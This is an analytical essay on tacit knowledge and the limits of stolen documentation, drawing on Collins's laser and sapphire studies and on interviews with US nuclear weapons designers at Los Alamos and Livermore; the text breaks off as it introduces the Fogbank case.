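# Tacit knowledge and the limits of stolen documentation in weapons and industrial programs

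## Tacit knowledge and why documents may not be enough

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words, and that they perhaps could not put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, but sociologists and historians have also looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories, factories and weapons programs. A government that steals a complete set of drawings for a machine it has never built may lack only the materials, money and time to build it. But the original builders may have known a good deal that they never recorded in the drawings, and the government would then have to work it out again.

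The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has completely put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can, so that impersonal means alone cannot convey it effectively. A manual may still convey part of a skill, and a skill that is unwritten today may be written down later. Know-how, the practical ability to make or operate something, is normally a mixture of explicit and tacit knowledge.

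People can therefore lose tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge held in many libraries is safe unless there is a social catastrophe, but a skill decays without practice and disappears if nobody learns it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of Stone Age flint knapping. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, but they had to re-create it without instructions, and nobody can be sure that they strike the stone as Stone Age people did. A thief with blueprints has far more to go on than an archaeologist with a flint axe, though how much more is an open question.

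### Where the idea comes from

Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, was a chemist before he became a philosopher. By the time he moved to Manchester in 1933, he had worked on industrial problems and held patents. He wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958, quoted in Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, 2026) that even making cloth and steel involves some "unspecifiable know-how" that is essential to the efficiency of the labour and the quality of the product. This implies that a newcomer without the know-how would make worse or more expensive steel, not that they could make none at all.

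*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling to explain how tacit knowledge works. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, and may have no idea, or quite a wrong one, of what those acts are. Shifting attention to them spoils the performance. An observer with a camera can identify some of the movements, which may help in training, but a learner who has practised each one separately still has to discover how to combine them.

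Polanyi argued that people can teach one another to cycle and swim without being able to put all of the knowledge into words. Teaching works, he said, only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and in doing so discovers what the teacher could not say. He thought the same of intellectual skills. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Recognizing a face is similar, and Polanyi used the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave bomb documents to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking about.

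Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) opens with the sentence that later writers quote most, "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether this means that we cannot tell everything at once or that some things can never be told. Polanyi himself wrote down a rule for staying on a bicycle. A rider travelling at speed v and off balance by an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, so the turn should be tighter when the tilt is greater and wider when the speed is higher. People don't ride by working this out, though a robot with quick enough reactions might. The same ability can therefore be explicit for a machine even though a person can acquire it only through practice.

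Polanyi also had a political reason to emphasize tacit knowledge. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to his fear that governments would take over the direction of science, as they had in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. If science depends on knowledge too personal for a state to possess, then officials should leave scientists alone. This political motive is a reason to judge what stolen blueprints are worth by looking at attempts to copy things rather than by relying on Polanyi's philosophy, though it does not make the idea wrong.

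### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying scientists who were trying to build a new laser, and had not heard of Polanyi until a referee pointed out the connection. Much later, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from writing it down.

Some tacit knowledge goes unstated for social or practical reasons, and Collins calls this relational. For example, an old warehouseman may be able to walk straight to any part in the building but not list where everything is. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but as long as he is reliable, it may be cheaper not to. People also keep secrets, find it easier to point at a thing than to describe it, or misjudge what a listener already knows and leave out something trivial but essential. Sometimes they omit a detail because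 nobody has noticed that it matters.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what other road users expect, which a person picks up by living among them. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that people could in principle make any piece of relational or somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who knows. He now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason".

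Some scholars dispute Collins's scheme. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that if I know something and do not tell you, the knowledge is explicit for me and you are simply ignorant, so nothing about it is tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the border between secret and tacit knowledge more interesting than Collins does, because it shows how unclear the line is. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that the evidence for collective knowledge is really evidence of people interacting, which can be explained without anything further held by the group.

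The dispute over terms hardly matters to a copier, since the stolen file lacks the knowledge either way. The kind of knowledge missing determines how long the gap will last. A longer document, or a spy with a better list of questions, can supply relational knowledge. A bodily skill takes practice, however good the manual is. If the copier lacks the shared judgment of a working group, it may have to build a group of its own, which takes years. Saying only that "tacit knowledge" held up a program therefore explains little.

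### The argument and what would count against it

Stripped down, the case against the value of stolen documents runs as follows.

1. Making a device that works takes skill as well as information.
2. The documents leave out part of that skill.
3. People acquire unwritten skill by working with someone who has it, or else they rebuild it by trial and error.
4. A thief who has only the documents has nobody to work with.
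5. So the thief has to rebuild the missing part by trial and error.

The conclusion follows, but it leaves open how long a competent team would need to replace the missing knowledge, which could be two weeks or ten years. MacKenzie and Spinardi lean toward the longer estimate. They argue that regaining a lost skill is not necessarily any easier than acquiring it the first time, and that people who rebuilt nuclear weapons from old diagrams after a gap of two generations or so would in a sense be reinventing them. Dennis claims more modestly that a program without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. Dennis's claim is enough for a government that only wants time to react, but anyone who relies on secrecy to prevent copying needs something like MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim to be true.

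A newcomer also has ways around the third step. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that earlier programs show a newcomer roughly how hard the task is, and that useful skills can come from neighbouring fields, in their case civilian nuclear power and conventional arms. They also cannot rule out simpler routes to a crude device. A thief who already employs good metallurgists and electronics engineers has less to rebuild than the bare argument implies.

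The skill can also be built into equipment. Early builders of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles, often could not get one to work without a former student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, although his group at Berkeley had published many papers on it. According to Dennis, the physicist Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success, though he might have succeeded without one. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for multiplying DNA, also depended at first on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers then built the procedure into a machine, and laboratories now buy the machine and train people to use it. How much a document leaves out therefore depends on whether the copier starts before or after such equipment is available.

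If the argument is right, copying from documents should be slow, and copiers should run into problems that the original builders had already solved. Their products should differ from the original, because teams working out their own solutions will not always find the same ones. Teams in personal contact with the builders should do better than teams that have only the documents. The last prediction is probably the strongest test, because it compares similar teams. Differences in the product are weaker evidence, because copiers also change designs on purpose to suit their own factories or needs.

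The argument would be weaker if a team with the documents and ordinary resources, but no contact with the builders, quickly made a working copy with little trial and error. It would also be weaker if personal contact made no difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the spread of nuclear weapons to several countries seems at first to be evidence against them, and they respond by examining the histories of those programs.

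### Other reasons why copying is slow

At least three things other than tacit knowledge can slow the copying of a technology, so slow copying alone is not evidence of tacit knowledge. Any history of a copied technology has to account for these other causes.

Documents may be incomplete because their owners withheld details on purpose. Collins quotes an account of Japanese pottery workshops in which the master is expected to guard his secrets and the apprentice to steal them by watching. Collins counts such secrets as relational tacit knowledge, but for judging stolen documents it is better to treat secrecy and skill separately, since a thief who obtains the uncensored file has overcome the secrecy but may still lack the skill. Insiders are a useful comparison because if people who had every paper, and whose colleagues wanted them to succeed, still struggled, secrecy doesn't explain their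 difficulty.

The copier may instead lack materials or machines. A team that understands a bomb perfectly cannot build one without fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves call control over it the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons up to the time they wrote. Whether a delay came before or after the materials arrived can help show if missing know-how caused it, but not always, because making the materials takes know-how too. Iran had what it needed to build gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) reports that many of them broke apart until the engineers realized that technicians were assembling them with bare hands and leaving traces of sweat. An instruction to wear gloves would have closed this gap in know-how.

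The third possibility is low effort. A small program with little money and wavering political support will be slow even with excellent teachers. Dennis quotes the scholar Steven Flank as saying that builders of nuclear systems face limits on everything, including money, political authority and imports. The number of years a project took therefore means little without some idea of how many people worked on it and how badly their government or firm wanted the result.

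### What a copier can obtain

So far the thief has had only documents. The thief can also steal, buy or hire other sources, which carry different parts of the know-how.

A document holds the explicit part. It costs almost nothing to duplicate, and the duplicate is as good as the original.

A finished specimen allows reverse engineering, which means working out how to make something by studying an example of it. A specimen can even carry details that its makers never knew were important. Early laser builders, for instance, copied the short electrical leads of existing designs without knowing why short leads worked. Thornton doubts that this should count as knowledge, given that nobody had it, but the copier still benefits. A specimen is a poor guide to the process, however, because a finished part may bear few traces of the order of the steps or of discarded attempts.

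Hiring an experienced builder is the classic remedy for what documents leave out, because a person can answer questions, notice mistakes and demonstrate hand movements. But one recruit has only part of the necessary skill. In weapons work, Dennis points out, the people who machine the materials and those who assemble the device have tacit knowledge distinct from the designers'.

Finally, a copier can obtain the working capability itself, in a form that the new owner can use without learning how it does the job. For example, the staff of a laboratory that buys a machine for the polymerase chain reaction can multiply DNA without ever having met the method's inventor, but they have not learned how to build the machine, let alone design a better one.

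A thief who steals one physical machine has only one machine, but can make many copies of a stolen AI model. Training is the expensive process that uses data to set a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi listed tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into intelligent machines. Training partly avoids this barrier because nobody has to write the skill out as rules. The file of weights can be copied as exactly as a drawing, but it contains a trained ability rather than a description of how to produce one. A thief might want to use the model as it is, adapt it, or build its successor, and the unwritten knowledge of the people who trained it may matter more for some of these aims than for others.

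## Laboratories that tried to copy a laser and a sapphire measurement

Much of the evidence that documents leave out essential skills goes back to *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a study of laser builders in the early 1970s. It followed attempts to build a transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Laboratories are a good place to look for such skills because a small team attempts a definite task with equipment it mostly has already. A shortage of materials or political support is therefore less likely to explain a failure than in a weapons program.

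### How the laser spread

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers get their energy from an electrical discharge that must spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the discharge usually collapses into an arc. Early in 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by using pulses of current too short for an arc to build up. It sent the pulses across the laser rather than along its length to keep the voltage manageable. By the autumn it also had a more sophisticated version, the double-discharge laser, in which a preliminary discharge prepares the gas for the main pulse. The work stayed secret until 1970.

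The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for things any laser laboratory would already have. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others, and interviewed their members at length. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain, to trace who had learned from whom.

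The laser suited this kind of study because anyone could see whether a copy worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that a working TEA laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Gravitational-wave detectors, which he studied at about the same time, were harder to study this way. In Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), an interview, he describes realizing that physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. He therefore could not tell which of them had acquired the skill.

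Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, whether journal articles, preprints or internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Of the twelve main transfers of skill that Collins mapped, four involved people moving for long periods, such as visiting fellows and students on placement. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

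Collins later called this "a very clean result". Every success followed contact, but attempts often failed even after contact, which led to more visits and calls. One British group that was new to the field built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work. They could not find out why and gave up.

### The capacitor lead and the banister rail

One detail missing from the written sources was the length of a wire. The laser stores the energy for each pulse in a large capacitor and releases it through a lead to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not how long the lead should be. Because the capacitor is big and heavy, someone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode. A longer lead has more inductance, or resistance to changes in current, so the pulse builds up more slowly. The design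 depends on a pulse too quick for an arc to form, so a laser with a long lead fails. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and their lasers worked.

This explanation comes from Collins's later writing and interviews, but his 1974 paper includes a similar story about a transformer. Another laboratory's laser worked because of the transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought hardly mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory recognized its importance only because of his previous experience.

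The other detail concerns the electrodes of one double-discharge laser, which had a curved shape called a Rogowski profile. The laboratory that designed the laser supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory roughed out the shape with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but the British laboratories tended to see one another as competitors.

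The electrode builders had a correct specification and lacked only the knowledge that they could ignore most of it. A thief with a complete set of drawings could easily have the same problem, because a drawing with a hundred dimensions may not show which five are critical.

More detail did not obviously solve the problem. One later article on the double-discharge laser included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory switched from aluminium to graphite electrodes and hired someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know the outcome when he published. In a passage from his 2010 book, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he writes that scientists who relied on papers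 alone failed even when the papers were this detailed. He does not say there how many attempts were made.

### The sapphire measurement

Nearly thirty years later Collins described a second case, in which laboratories tried to copy a measurement. Sapphire crystals ring like bells when they vibrate, some for much longer than others. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time it takes to die down to about 37% of its starting size. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they would add less noise.

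According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had for about 20 years been reporting Q values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸. Laboratories at Stanford, Caltech, Glasgow and Perth tried to repeat the result, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the ringing takes nearly an hour to fall to 37% of its initial amplitude with the Russian Q, and less than seven minutes with the best Western one.

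As with the laser, success is easy to recognize. Energy can leak out of the crystal in many ways, but hardly anything can add energy by accident, so a careless experimenter gets a reading that is too low. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and watches the vibration fade. Some energy is always lost to friction where the thread touches the crystal, and to the thread, its clamp and the remaining air. The experimenter needs skill to keep all these losses small at once.

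Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and in three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions without measuring a Q above 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours of work in a week, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

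The missing practice was a collection of habits. Checkhov used much shorter threads than the Glasgow group, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours they had spent pumping before each run. He also greased the thread. In one method he put lard on a thicker thread, wiped most of it off, and hung the crystal on it to leave a thin ring of grease, then replaced it with the fine silk. In the other he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

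In the popular version of the story, told in *Nature*'s 2014 editorial *A little knowledge*, Western researchers struggled with lubricants for years until they noticed that the Russians' grease came from the nose. In Collins's own account, the Russians used the two methods interchangeably, and skin grease did not work for everyone because some experimenters' skin was too dry. The leader of the Glasgow group thought the most important lesson was patience. His team used to accept a value after it had come up several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

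The visits also gave the Glasgow group the confidence to continue through months of failure. Within days of arriving in Moscow, they were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, although they had not seen a high reading there. A government that copies a weapon after seeing it explode already has this confidence, so Collins's cases may overstate how much it would lose by having no contact with the builders.

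### How far the two cases support the conclusion

Secrecy is the obvious alternative explanation for the failures, and Collins found a good deal of it. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told him that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Some of the failures are therefore evidence only of what scientists choose to publish.

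But visitors missed crucial details even when their hosts were open with them, because the hosts did not know which details were crucial. One of the inventors said he had four conflicting theories of how the double-discharge laser worked. The two Canadian firms that bought rights to the laser received continuing advice from the inventors as well as engineers' drawings. This is consistent with the drawings not being enough, though firms often buy advice simply to save time.

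The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Collins observed what laboratories chose to do, and nobody assigned some to work from documents and others to make visits. A scientist who wants a laser will probably telephone someone who has one, since that is quicker than months of experiment. Every successful laboratory did so, which shows that contact was useful. To show that it was necessary, one would need to know how long the teams without contact kept trying and how capable they were, which Collins does not report.

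His way of finding laboratories also made him likely to miss the most important counterexample, a team that had built the laser on its own from journal articles, because other laboratories would not think to name it. Collins anticipated this and looked for isolated teams in three other ways: a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications, and a search for papers citing the original work. He found none, but these checks located only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven laboratories he already knew about. If each check was as likely to find an isolated team as a known laboratory, and the checks were independent, all three would have missed such a team with probability 4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7, or about one in five. More likely than not, no such team existed, but the checks were too weak to rule it out.

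Other groups came close to doing without a teacher. Collins allowed that someone might reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it, and noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the double-discharge version. In the sapphire case, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999, only weeks after the success in Glasgow, that it had independently replicated the Russian results using tungsten wire. These examples fit the view that a capable group can work out the missing details for itself, though doing so takes extra time, and they count against any claim that the skill can spread only by personal contact.

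Collins also warned that he had picked a case that suited his argument unusually well. The TEA laser was new, so its builders had not learned the relevant skills as students. Engineers copying an older kind of machine would probably already have more of the unwritten knowledge.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

In the sapphire paper, Collins identified five classes of knowledge that pass between laboratories through personal contact. This scheme predates his division into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, and is more useful for working out what a particular document lacks.

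| Class | Why the document lacks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realize that the learner needs it, and the learner does not know to ask | The very short threads in the Moscow experiments |
| Ostensive | Words and diagrams convey it badly, but pointing or demonstrating works | How much grease to leave on the crystal |
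| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | The short capacitor lead, before anyone had thought about its inductance |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), a working-paper version of the study, gives Stradivari's varnish as an example of unrecognized knowledge. The violin maker passed it on to his apprentices long before anyone understood the importance of its properties.

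Knowledge in any of these classes may be missing from a stolen file, either because it was unwritten, meaning that someone could have put it in the document but did not, or because it was unwritable, meaning that no document could convey it, however long and honest. A failed copy is evidence that something was unwritten, but it takes much more evidence to show that it was unwritable.

By this test, most of the laser failures involve knowledge that could have been written down but was not. A sentence telling the builder to mount the capacitor next to the electrode would have prevented the problem with the lead, and another saying that a roughly filed curve is good enough would have prevented the problem with the electrodes. Several of Checkhov's habits are just as easy to write down, including the short thread, the silk and the shorter pumping time.

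Some of this was already in a 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues, which recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. The book also had a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group had been using a different grease and longer threads. Readers can therefore miss a published detail because they have no way of telling that it matters more than the details around it.

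The amount of grease and the care needed with the clamp are the best candidates for knowledge that can't be written down. Too much grease let the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow experimenter could look at the band of grease and judge that there was not quite enough, but had no words for the right amount. A laboratory might still record the amount without words, by photographing a good band of grease or weighing the thread before and after greasing it. The Nature editorial points to a journal that requires scientists to film their methods for this kind of reason.

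Scientists can partly document how much patience an experiment requires. Collins proposed that they report how hard an experiment was, and drafted a sample note in which the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, while later ones took around seven runs each. Readers of such a note would know to keep trying for longer than a week.

The fifth class is the best candidate for knowledge that nobody could write down, but Collins found no sign that any of it had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the broad language of their science. So neither study contains a clear example of such knowledge. The studies do show that unwritten details can delay a competent team for months, and that the team may be unable to tell which details it lacks.

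Unrecognized knowledge is a problem for anyone relying on stolen papers. It could be written down in principle, but at the time of the theft nobody knows it is there. A thief who took every file from the Canadian laboratory in 1970 would have found four contradictory theories of the double-discharge laser and probably nothing about the transformer's inductance.

The gap tends to shrink as more people try to make copies. Once builders understood the capacitor lead, anyone could explain it in a sentence. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating earlier studies and similarly found that the attempt forced them to think about what counted as the same experiment and how much it depended on skill and experience. Documents stolen some years after an invention may therefore be much more useful than documents from its first months,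 if someone has written down what the failed copies revealed.

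## Evidence from inside the American nuclear weapons laboratories

Staff at the American nuclear weapons laboratories can read the files that a foreign spy would most like to steal. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, in California, has competed with it since 1952. An employee with the right clearance can consult decades of drawings, reports and test data, and also has access to fissile material, machine shops and experienced colleagues. If such people still take years to learn the work, or fail at it, secrecy and shortages explain less of their difficulty than they would in a foreign weapons program.

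The founders of Los Alamos expected to need few people. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the first plans for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi use this growth to show how much work, most of it engineering, remained once the nuclear physics was on paper. They admit that the physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, rather than tacit knowledge. Because the growth in staff is consistent with either explanation, they also asked weapons designers what they knew and how they had learned it.

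### What the designers meant by judgment

Between 1989 and 1991 MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them. The interviewers could ask how people designed weapons, though they did not seek security clearance or ask about the features of particular weapons.

By then the work had become routine, and some staff found it dull. Designers simulated explosions with computer programs, which they called codes, that typically ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. The underlying physics was well established, and the laboratories had always had the fastest computers in the world. Under these conditions, explicit knowledge should have replaced experience if it ever could in weapons design.

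One American nuclear weapons designer told interviewers that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another estimated that the computer codes used to predict explosions accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers therefore adjusted each code to fit past explosions, and would not use a new one until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even then, they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it.

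A computer code could predict a test result correctly and still be wrong. Instruments recorded the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, so several different models could fit the same measurement. A model that fit might be badly wrong in other circumstances, and the designers could not tell which circumstances those were. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were experiments to check the models rather than trials of a particular weapon.

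The designers relied on what they called "judgment" where codes and tests fell short. This was a feel for what would work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much a weapon's age, low temperature, or slight manufacturing differences mattered. There were far too many such variations to test them all.

One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". This is probably the most direct evidence in the interviews, since the designer had the knowledge, the clearance and the wish to pass it on. But it was a single attempt by one person, and "too dynamic" may mean only that the book would have gone out of date as fast as it was written, not that the knowledge was impossible to write down.

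The interviewees said that a newcomer with a background in the right kind of physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Their estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy, and one put the peak at eighty, around 1976. Younger designers took their computer results to senior colleagues for review, which could be harsh. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test, and that reactions to proposals had left men in tears.

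The factories also depended on unwritten skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a statement that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, and that workers in the plants learned to "bridge the gaps". When a part was nicked or scratched, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore was handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. The laser builders had much the same difficulty judging how accurate their electrodes had to be.

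### Whether the designers exaggerated

Some of the testimony came from people who were fighting a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. A designer who says that nothing can replace the experience gained from testing is also defending the tests, and perhaps a job. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection and reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Computing specialists had a professional interest in claiming that the codes were good enough, but they did not claim this either, and some gave reasons for thinking the codes were inadequate.

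A 1993 discussion at Los Alamos is also evidence against simple self-interest as a motive. Twenty-two leading current and retired staff met to consider the laboratory's future, and several feared that, without tests, people would certify weapons on very little data. One suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The record shows no dissent. This would be an odd proposal from people trying to protect their jobs, though it could be read as a bargaining position.

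These replies address deliberate exaggeration better than honest error. People who learned the same craft in the same two laboratories may agree about what it requires and still be mistaken. An earlier pause in testing, the three-year voluntary moratorium that the United States began in 1958, provides a partial check. Interviewees recalled that confidence in the codes rose during those years, especially as senior staff left. An underground test afterwards showed that designers had severely underestimated the effect of ageing on some weapons. The confidence in the codes was therefore misplaced, as the interviewees said, but the episode does not show that an experienced designer's judgment would have been any better.

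Most of the interviewees had also worked only on compact, highly refined warheads with little margin for error. Everyone involved agreed that experience matters for such warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the role of judgment is more disputable for simpler and larger weapons.

The estimate of the training time has barely changed in more than thirty years. A physicist quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992, so newcomers can no longer learn from tests of their own. Many take TITANS, a three-year course that occupies up to 20 hours a week and admits 10 to 15 students. The laboratory set it up in 1996 because nobody can learn to make a nuclear weapon at university, as *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025) explains.

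Newcomers spend only part of those years of training acquiring tacit knowledge. Much of what they have to learn is explicit but classified, and a course with lectures and homework suggests that teachers can convey a good deal of it. They also spend time finding documents. The team designing a new warhead, the W93, gathered its essential reading in one place, which the laboratory estimates saves each recruit 55 hours of searching. A thief with the same files would have to do the same reading. I would treat five to ten years as an upper limit, perhaps a high one, on the time it takes to learn what is unwritten.

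### Knowledge in the exchange between people

Los Alamos now tries to record its experts before they retire. Over eight years, a small team has made more than 100 videos of staff talking about their work. Ron Cosimi, a former director of nuclear tests, told the magazine that knowledge used to pass "from one brain to another" and that much of it is now gone. On this view, each expert holds a stock of knowledge that is lost unless they pass it on before they leave.

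Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has proposed revising both this picture and MacKenzie and Spinardi's account. He holds that tacit knowledge lies in exchanges between people rather than in any one person's head, a view close to Turner's objection to Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

Much of what the designers described fits Sims's view. The decision about a scratched part needed both the factory, which could describe the scratch, and the designer, who understood what the part was for. A young designer's simulation became a credible proposal only after older colleagues had questioned it. Sims's view would also explain why the textbook failed, if its author's best judgments came in response to problems that other people brought. A video has the same weakness, because it cannot contain an expert's judgment on a case the expert never considered.

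If Sims is right, a laboratory could lose a skill without anybody forgetting anything, by closing a plant or splitting up people who used to consult each other. A thief who recruited a single designer would gain less than the designer's experience suggests, and would do better to recruit several who had worked together. The interviews cannot show whether Sims is right, because people who consult each other every day also build up memories of their own. A better test would be to follow experts who move to a new organization alone and see how much of their skill they keep.

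### Livermore's first tests

Livermore opened in September 1952 with a staff that had access to the documents but little experience. Its core was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Even the founder, Edward Teller, had spent the war mostly on ideas for a hydrogen bomb rather than on the practical side of the atomic bomb.

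Livermore staff with the right clearance could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data. Los Alamos also gave some technical help, and Livermore's first director described the Los Alamos managers as formally correct. But staff at the two laboratories disliked each other, which made it harder for them to work together in person. Teller had criticized Los Alamos, and its staff felt they had not received proper credit for the first hydrogen bomb test.

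Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, were both fizzles, meaning that they released far less energy than intended. The first did not destroy the tower that held the device. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955.

Dennis presents these failures as a sign of how hard it was for competent people to make a weapon even with equal access to classified information. But Dennis also notes that Livermore's designers wanted to build something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, which weakens the lesson considerably. Their first devices used an untried core material, apparently in the hope of making smaller bombs, and experienced designers might have failed with the same idea. First tests in other countries seem generally to have succeeded, although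 those teams had less to read, which also suggests that the choice of design caused much of the trouble at Livermore.

Livermore's failures show that access to Los Alamos's results did not enable newcomers to predict how a different design would behave. The files recorded what had worked, and Livermore spent about two years learning the rest through its own tests. The failures do not show whether the files were sufficient to reproduce a proven Los Alamos bomb, because Livermore did not build one before trying new designs. A team that could reproduce a stolen design might still have the same difficulty when it tried to improve on it.

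### Fogbank

Fogbank is a better test of copying, because this time the Americans were trying to repeat their own work. It is a material used in some nuclear weapons, and the government keeps what it is and does classified. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed Fogbank again.

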